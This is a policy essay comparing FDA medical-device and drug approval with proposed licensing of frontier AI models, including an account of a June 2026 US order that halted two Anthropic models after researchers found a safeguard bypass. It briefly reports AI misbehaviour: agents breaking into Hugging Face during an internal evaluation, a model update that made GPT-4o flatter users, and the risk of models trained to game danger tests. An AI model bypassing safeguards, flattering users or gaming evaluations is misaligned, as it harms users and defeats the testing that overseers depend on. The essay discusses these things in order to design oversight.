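| New devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
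| Share later recalled | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with the most serious kind of recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Average review time, first half of 2026 | 156 days | 599 days |

PMA took about 402 days on average last year, a figure raised by a few very slow cases. The short route is about eight months faster than that average. It also keeps the full review manageable, because the FDA would have had 92 times as many PMA applications if every device had needed one.

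Devices that went through the lighter review seem to have fared better on recalls. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that PMA devices had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall, and 7.3 times the hazard of a recall in the most serious class, compared with those given the lighter review. Most earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, often because they counted recalls without counting how many devices had used each route.

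The comparison mostly suggests that the sorting works, since riskier devices tend to end up in the stricter route. It doesn't show that clinical trials make devices dangerous. A pacemaker can kill when it fails, and the FDA watches PMA devices more closely after approval and records a fault under the original approval even if a later change to the device caused it. The comparison also can't show how many 510(k) recalls a fuller review would have prevented. Because so many devices take the 510(k) route, it still accounted for 216 of the 232 devices with the most serious recalls. A licensing office that watched only the models in its top tier could likewise miss most of the serious failures.

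Some high-risk devices went through the wrong route. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 of them through 510(k), according to GAO figures cited in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Congress had meant to allow this only temporarily, for older types of device, but the FDA took decades to end it. Of 113 recalls in the most serious class from 2005 to 2009, 80 involved 510(k) devices, and 13 of those 80 involved high-risk devices that would normally have needed PMA. A PMA trial might have revealed some of the faults sooner, although such trials are often too small to detect rare ones.

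### A chain of small steps

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier predicate. After several rounds, a new device can be very different from anything the FDA has fully examined. Critics call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a case that began in 1995, when the FDA cleared a system that screened samples for illicit drugs. That system was the predicate for software that helped diagnose autoimmune disease, cleared in 2005, and that software was the predicate for a test that identifies where a cancer began, cleared in 2008. The three products had little in common except that each used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

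Faults may pass down such a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and found no public clinical data for any of them. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have such a recall themselves. Part of that difference may come from the type of device, since two infusion pumps can both be risky without sharing a design fault. But the law lets a maker cite a recalled device as a predicate, which is hard to defend when the comparison is meant to substitute for evidence of safety.

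An AI licensing office could create the same problem much faster. Suppose it gives the short review to any model that scores at most 10% above its predecessor on a danger test. Ten releases could then raise the score by 159% without a full review, and a developer that releases a model every two months would reach that level in 20 months. The steps may also be too small to measure. METR's confidence intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, were far too wide to detect a 10% change. And once a model scores 100% on a test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, its successor can't score higher even if it is much more dangerous.

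The remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full review. If the office allowed a total rise of 25%, the first two releases would pass at 10% and 21% above that model, and the third, at 33%, would get a full review. The office should also require a full review after a fixed period, in case its tests have missed a change. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) suggests looking for devices whose product code or risk class differs from the predicate's. For AI, a similar warning sign would be a chat model whose successor can control a computer.

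### Drugs approved on early evidence

Conditional approval allows a product onto the market before all the evidence is in, on terms that limit the risk or require the rest of the evidence later. The FDA has the longest record with it. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the agency created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. It accepts evidence that a drug changes something quicker to measure than survival, such as tumour size, if that change is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

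Many patients received useful drugs years earlier this way, especially for HIV and cancer. But the trials often ran late. A company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

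Withdrawal could be slow even after a trial had failed. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested this, and the agency did not end the approval until 2023. Some drugs also kept their approval without being shown to help patients live longer or better. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown such a benefit for 43% of these uses, although the FDA had converted 63% to ordinary approvals.

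Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

An AI office would face a similar choice with biological dangers. It could license a model based on its answers to laboratory questions and require the results of the slower study with beginners later, but only if that study had already started. A newer model might well have replaced the one studied by the time the results arrived, but they would still help the office judge the next model. The office should also make the licence expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the evidence, so that officials don't have to win a long dispute to revoke it.

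### Vouchers for a two-month review

In June 2025 the FDA, led by commissioner Marty Makary, announced an experiment with national priority vouchers, which would cut the review of chosen drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies could qualify by meeting an urgent medical need, but also by lowering prices or moving production to the United States. They had to submit their manufacturing data and proposed labelling at least 60 days before the full application, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). A panel of senior officials then discussed each drug in a one-day meeting.

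The reviews were fast, but their measured length depends on the starting date. *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that Makary counted from the day the FDA accepted an application, which left out about two months after submission. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, counted from the day the FDA announced the voucher.

| Drug | Days from acceptance, as Makary counted | Days from submission | Days from voucher announcement |
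|---|---|---|---|
| Hernexeos, for lung cancer | 44 | 104 | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination, for myeloma | 55 | 90 | 80 |
| Higher-dose Wegovy, for obesity | not reported | 54 | 133 |

The group's average for the first seven approvals was 102 days, but this is a poor measure of review time. Some companies applied long after getting a voucher, while the FDA approved one drug three days after announcing its voucher. Counting from submission is fairest to both sides. By that count, Wegovy was the only drug in the table to meet the two-month target, and its application was for a new dose of a drug the FDA already knew well.

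The programme's critics worried most about who got the vouchers. The Center for Science in the Public Interest counted 10 drugs, out of the 22 chosen, from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and 13 that the FDA had given no reason for choosing. Six days after President Trump ordered vouchers for suitable psychedelic drugs, the FDA announced three. Sanofi reportedly asked to withdraw a diabetes drug from the programme after a senior political appointee became involved in its review. The Associated Press found that officials were unsure who had the legal authority to approve voucher drugs.

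The FDA says on its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page that the legal standards were the same and that the usual review centres made the final decisions. The agency turned down one voucher drug, bitopertin, so a voucher did not guarantee approval. But Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, argued that one or two months was too short for a thorough evaluation, as Eglovitch reported in *DIA* (2026). There is too little evidence so far to tell whether the faster reviews missed anything.

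The vouchers seem unlikely to continue in their original form. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that the FDA had quietly shelved them and that the senior panel was dormant, although the agency said work was continuing. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs. Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, la FDA américaine aurait mis en suspens le programme*, a French version of the same story, reports that the programme had brought approval forward by eight months or more for several of them.

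Priority also takes reviewers away from other work. The consumer group cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin for a time. In the simple queue from earlier, with two applications a month and an average wait of two months, suppose half the applicants get priority and the team drops other work whenever a priority application arrives. The average wait falls to 20 days for priority applicants and rises to 100 for everyone else. If only a tenth get priority, the averages are 13 days and 65. An AI office could therefore keep a fast lane for rare emergencies, such as a model that defenders need during a cyberattack, without delaying other applicants much, but opening it to every developer with political connections would cause long delays for the rest.

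### Releasing a model in stages

Developers already use something like conditional approval voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or defend widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer, which it does not name, launched a model first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and promised wider access within weeks. The date and description fit OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The same day, the government used a list of trusted partners to relax an export restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

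OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and gave users different levels of access. Selected organisations received the model from 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of vetted testers can use the model's full abilities.

A licensing office could make these stages a formal condition. It might license a model for named partners after the main danger tests, and for the public once the developer had fixed the faults and passed a retest. This gives the developer a stronger incentive to finish the work than accelerated approval gives a drug company, which can sell to every eligible patient while its trial continues. The developer earns most of its money only after finishing the work for the next stage.

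Partners are good at finding software flaws and telling the developer where the model is unreliable, but their experience is much weaker evidence about misuse. If none of 50 partners misuses a model, the office can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of similar organisations would, and a bank's security team is very different from the people the office expects to misuse it. Permission for public release should therefore depend on how well the safeguards withstand new attacks and whether vulnerable systems have been repaired, rather than on a month without incidents among partners.

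The length of the partner stage also matters. AISI's results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks came out 25 days after the release began. With a 30-day partner stage, the results would have been public before most people could use the model. But partners get a head start over competitors who are not on the list, so the office, rather than the developer, should approve the list and limit the length of the stage.

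Staging works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Mayer Brown reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was able to disable its Mythos and Fable models for all users worldwide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people hold complete copies on machines it doesn't know about, and they can share those copies or remove the safeguards. The developer can delete its download page and release a safer version, but nobody has to switch. An office could let the developer begin with hosted access, then treat publication of the weights as a separate and final decision that needs the full review.

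### When an update needs a new licence

Developers keep changing their models after release. They adjust filters, retrain the models on new examples, connect them to new tools and make them cheaper to run. A licensing law has to specify which of these changes count as substantial modifications, meaning changes large enough to require a new review.

Reviewing every update would overload the office. Suppose 2.25 new models arrive each month, as before, and each later receives six updates. The office would then get 13.5 updates a month. Even if each took a tenth as long as a full review, the workload of its three teams would rise from 90% of their capacity to 144%, and the queue would grow without limit.

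Medical devices show how large this multiplication can be. Emergo by UL counted 41 new premarket approvals (PMAs) in 2025 and 2,210 supplements, which are approved changes to existing PMA devices, or about 54 supplements for every new approval. The FDA handles this volume by sorting the changes too. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, a significant design change that needs substantial clinical data gets the heaviest review. Other significant changes go through a 180-day supplement, and the agency and the company can settle a minor change together in a meeting.

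Lighter reviews have sometimes missed serious faults. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, reached patients through a supplement to an earlier approval. Hundreds of thousands of people worldwide received the wire before it was recalled in 2007 because it could fracture. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports a study that linked supplements to a higher risk of recall. A long series of supplements can also turn a device into something essentially new, as a chain of predicates can.

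The EU's AI Act treats a change to an AI system as substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Under a simpler test the Commission suggests for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The test is easy to apply, but removing a model's safeguards may take only a tiny fraction of that amount.

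Small updates can also have effects the developer didn't expect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began reversing the change three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. A licensing office would do better to judge an update by its results. It would require a new review if the model's score on a danger test exceeded the last fully reviewed version's score by more than a set margin, if its safeguards became weaker, or if it gained tools or users that the original review had not considered.

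The office can approve many other changes in advance. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another application. Anything outside the plan still needs the usual review. To keep small changes from adding up from one device to the next, the law says a later device may be compared only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one altered under the plan.

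For a frontier model, such a plan could let the developer retrain its misuse filter every week on newly discovered attacks. After each change, the developer would test the filter on a fixed set of old attacks and a new set from the office. If the filter stopped fewer attacks than before, the developer would have to restore the previous version within hours and report the failure. The office could inspect the logs and repeat a few tests.

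An approved update plan works less well for retraining the main model. The maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans can list nearly everything the software does and measure whether an update makes it worse. A frontier model's developer can't list everything the model might learn to do, so an approved plan could cover changes whose effects neither the developer nor the office had thought to test. The office could still allow small amounts of retraining for narrow purposes, such as better answers about tax forms, if tests showed no meaningful rise in danger. A new training run meant to make the model generally more capable should require a new application, even if the developer keeps the old name.

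## Published criteria, reasons and appeals

Before it retrains a model, a developer needs to know how large a rise in a danger score would require a new application. If the office publishes its limits, its methods and the list of documents it wants, developers can run similar tests and repair faults before they file. The testers would still run every first-round test, but in the earlier timetable, repairing faults before filing would save a late-submitted model nine days and its test team five. With three teams and 2.25 applications a month, the average wait before a review begins would fall from 98 days to about 49 if half of developers did this, and to about 28 if all of them did.

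The gain is real only if developers remove the danger instead of training the model to pass the tests. The office therefore has to keep the test questions secret and change them often.

Public timing records help developers plan their launches and let outsiders see whether some companies get faster treatment. With about 27 applications a year, the office could publish the dates for each one instead of an average, which would hide a favoured applicant. Written reasons take a few days to prepare, but a refused developer can use them to see what to fix. They also make it harder for an official to reject a model on a hunch or approve one as a favour.

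A right of appeal lets someone outside the office correct a mistaken refusal. It does little to correct mistaken approvals, because the people a dangerous model might harm seldom know about the application. If only applicants can appeal, officials who want to avoid disputes have a reason to approve doubtful models. The office's testers and its outside technical panel should therefore be able to request reconsideration too.

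Some reasons will contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The office can put that material in a protected annex, open only to the developer, the reviewers and the appeal body, and publish the rest. In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models with almost none of these arrangements in place.

### The export-licence order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a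 wide range of forbidden abilities. No law required the government to approve the release, but Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said it had done so.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

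In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security problem and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick gave a legal ground and named the users he feared but did not identify the fault Anthropic would have to repair.

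Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but thought it minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that no safeguards are perfect, so no developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

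Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter that Sunday, and any government tester could repeat the comparison with other models. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* says the administration accused Anthropic of failing to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

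The customer that brought the legal challenge, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that it sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

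Lawyers at Mayer Brown considered the government's legal theory novel in several ways. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

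No judge ruled on these points because Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Court review is also limited. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department lacked the power it used or breached the Constitution. Appeals within the department go to the under secretary who runs its export control bureau, and in this case his superior had signed the letter.

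Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

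In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company also promised to look for and address security risks, agree protocols with the government for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

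If Anthropic's comparison is right, the public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks while the company removed an ability that anyone could get from other models. The government has not published a technical finding that would let outsiders check the comparison.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence without their formal agreement, even when the requirement stops a product worldwide.

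The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Commerce Department's assessments came from CAISI.

Transformer describes a much smaller role for CAISI. The centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic disabled it, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the model.

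Both accounts could be true if officials had CAISI's results and gave them little weight. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, Lutnick overrode the government's own testers, but his order is easier to defend if they had found something worrying by then. A two-page public summary would settle the question. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June, although its report on GLM-5.2 came out in July.

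The Commerce Department acted three days after the release and needed nobody's consent, so it was as fast as any advocate of a single office could want. But it had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify stopping a model, and no independent team had to confirm the fault first. Export law was also poorly suited to the purpose because it let the department regulate only foreign users, which in practice meant shutting out everyone. The department might instead have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days. It is not known whether officials considered this.

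The lack of public reasons was especially damaging because the administration and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The June order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but the administration gave outsiders no evidence to rule out a connection.

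The order affected other developers too. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member that companies now knew his bureau had the tools to restrict their models if they did not follow the voluntary path in the president's executive order. A developer that stays out of the voluntary scheme may therefore face an export order.

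### Acting first and explaining within days

There is still a good case for acting within hours when a danger may be urgent. A working jailbreak can spread online in an evening. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards. If Amazon's technique had unlocked all of those abilities, a two-week consultation would have given attackers that long to use them. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted the legal theory but thought public evidence supported the fear of use by foreign military intelligence.

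Stopping a hosted model is also easy to reverse, and Anthropic had Fable 5 running again within a day. But the stop cut off defenders as well as attackers, and companies such as Legion lost a product they depended on.

A licensing law could resolve much of this conflict by making urgent orders provisional. American aviation law already has a suitable procedure. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an independent ruling on the emergency by 19 June, a week before the partial exemption.

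The government can let a company respond to the evidence against it while keeping classified material secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. The ruling concerned property Ralls already owned, so it might not protect a developer facing an export order. Congress could still write the same rule into a licensing law.

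The law could also end an emergency order after 14 days unless the office had given written reasons and a second team had reproduced the fault. Repeating a known jailbreak takes hours, so the requirement to reproduce the fault would not delay an office that had found a real jailbreak.

### The confidential review framework

Departments finished the voluntary review framework by the executive order's 1 August deadline, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented the framework to selected companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the presentation. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor heard that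 they had not seen the details before the meeting. They may have seen only an early version.

Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

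Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the test results more relevant, but reviewers lose the chance to prepare on an earlier checkpoint. Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), had 26 other signatories, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements and procedures made public. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers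 because smaller firms and open-source laboratories can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left such firms out of its discussions.

Companies taking part in the process have been less critical. In June Sam Altman said the process for GPT-5.6 was not quite what OpenAI thought optimal. In September he called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His praise is weak evidence, because OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place.

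Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in early September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's article that links to the government's letter, adds that officials withheld all 60 pages they found. Seven of those pages are the framework, dated 31 July. No release or revised version seems to have appeared by early December.

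The government cited exemptions for the framework that cover classified information, material protected by another law, and internal or privileged documents such as policy advice. The classification exemption seems inconsistent with an official's statement to reporters in August that the administration would not broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The exemption for policy advice normally covers discussion before a decision, but the framework was a finished policy that officials had already presented to companies. Parts of the text may still be properly classified, and a court could decide this by reading it in private.

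Secrecy has security benefits. A published cyber benchmark could show foreign governments which attacks American agencies know how to test for. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. They might also share less about their designs if they feared a leak, and spies would learn from a public list of trusted partners whose accounts to steal. These are good reasons to withhold test questions, exact cut-offs, trade secrets and some partners' names, but poor reasons to hide which dangers count, who decides or how long each step should take.

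The government has been more open elsewhere. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is also public, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives dates for carrying it out, such as 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. But Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the accord leaves unclear when, and on what grounds, the government may intervene. Developers had the same uncertainty after the June order.

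### What drug regulators publish

Drug regulators also handle trade secrets and disputed evidence, and they publish far more. Under a 2007 law, the FDA must release its review documents, with trade secrets removed, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The documents include a summary of disagreements with the company and within the review team, and how the agency resolved them. Publication itself doesn't delay approval because it follows the decision, but reviewers who expect outsiders to read their work may write more slowly and cautiously.

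The European Medicines Agency publishes a European public assessment report on each medicine it evaluates, including those it recommends refusing. For decades, the FDA instead kept its rejection letters confidential and left companies to describe them. In a 2015 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who had access to the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. The companies had issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and their press releases for 13 others gave none of the FDA's reasons. The companies had disclosed 14% of the statements in the letters. In 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with more than 200.

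A developer's own safety report is therefore a poor substitute for the office's findings, particularly after a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports that are much longer than a drug company's press release, but like the drug company, they choose what to include.

The European agency also has an established appeal process. A company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days to submit detailed grounds. The committee then appoints new lead assessors and has another 60 days to reach its final opinion. A frontier model could easily lose its lead in that time, so an appeal over an AI license would have to be much shorter, perhaps ten days, and limited to the disputed finding.

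A narrow appeal is safer and faster than a full second review. If every refused developer could get a fresh review from a second team, and either team could grant the licence, the error rates used earlier imply that the share of safe models refused would fall from 10% to 1%, but the share of dangerous models licensed would rise from 20% to 36%. The appeal body should therefore overturn a refusal only if it finds a specific error in the tests or the reasoning, such as a reported jailbreak that nobody can reproduce.

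### What an AI office could publish

Much of what drug regulators release has an equivalent for frontier models, and the hazardous parts are usually easy to separate.

| Subject | Public | Protected annex |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Dangers covered, thresholds in words, required documents | Test questions and exact cut-offs |
| Timing | Dates of each filing, clock stop and decision, once the model is public or refused | Names of models still in development |
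| Test results | Methods, number of runs, uncertainty and main findings | Working jailbreaks, unrepaired software flaws, biological methods |
| Decision | Reasons, conditions, dissenting opinions and the responsible official | Classified evidence and trade secrets |
| Trusted partners | Rules for choosing them | Names that would attract attackers |

Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see why it did or didn't qualify, even if the list of partners stayed secret.

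The office would also need a public scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. An office shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates. But if there had been an agreed scale in June, the two sides could have argued about a particular score instead of whether any jailbreak justified a shutdown.

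Material in the annex can be published later. A software flaw is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the update. Security researchers often publish flaws after 90 days for this reason, and the office could review each annex on a similar schedule. The office shouldn't decide alone what remains secret, because secrecy could also hide the office's own mistakes. The appeal body should be able to read the whole file and order the office to publish anything it has withheld without good reason.

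## Approval before release or power to stop a model afterwards

Critics of licensing argue that even a well-run office would hold up every model to catch a few dangerous ones. They would let developers release models without permission and have the government act only against those that prove dangerous. The American AI Security Act would require review before release, but the other main bills in Congress take something like the critics' approach, as do the EU and the American states with frontier AI laws.

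### The case against waiting for permission

Requiring approval before release mostly delays safe models. If one model in ten is dangerous, delaying the other nine makes nobody safer. During the delay, a hospital can't use the better model to find flaws in its software, while attackers may be looking for the same flaws with a model from a country that requires no licence.

Licensing could also shield the largest developers from competition. A firm that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a $3 million application fee, but it may not have enough money to wait for approval. Google can keep selling its older models during a three-month review, whereas a new company with a single product would have to pay salaries without any sales. Established developers will also have been through the process before.

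Foreign competition adds to the problem because a licensing office can delay only developers within its jurisdiction. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights while an American model is awaiting approval, Americans can download the Chinese model, which the office has never examined.

Regulators also know less about a new model than its developers do, so they may test for the wrong things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He was criticising a shutdown bill, but the argument applies even more to a licence, which rewards a developer for passing a particular set of tests. Reason also attributes America's lack of a commercial drone industry to years of approvals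 and paperwork, although cheaper Chinese manufacturing surely contributed.

Ordinary use reveals faults that testers miss. Amazon's method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards became known only after the release. The government had reportedly approved that release, so a licence would probably not have prevented the problem.

### What a later order cannot undo

An order to stop a model prevents only future harm. If someone has already used the model's advice to release a pathogen, shutting the model down the next day won't contain the outbreak. If the developer has published the weights, the order can't retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

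The government's limited knowledge is at least as much of a problem after release as before it. In an emergency, officials have only hours to judge a model that they might otherwise have studied for weeks. A prior review leaves them with a file on the model, a working test environment and people who know the model, which would help them decide whether a reported jailbreak justified a shutdown.

Some harm happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. A deployment licence wouldn't have stopped this either, because OpenAI wasn't asking to deploy anything. The attack is a reason to supervise how developers use models internally, whichever system governs release.

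A law can answer the objection about new firms by exempting them. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office has published material praising his FRONTIER Act for tying its duties to large investments in AI and so leaving smaller innovators free to build. A licensing law could do the same, although a small company with a dangerous model would then escape review. The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unreviewed foreign models, but it couldn't easily stop people from running downloaded ones on their own machines.

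### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed alternative to licensing is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or at release, but could release the model before anyone had read the report.

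Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. Because it would examine the company continuously instead of reviewing each model, no queue would form before a release.

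The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of a single incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment and without first giving the developer a chance to fix the fault. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

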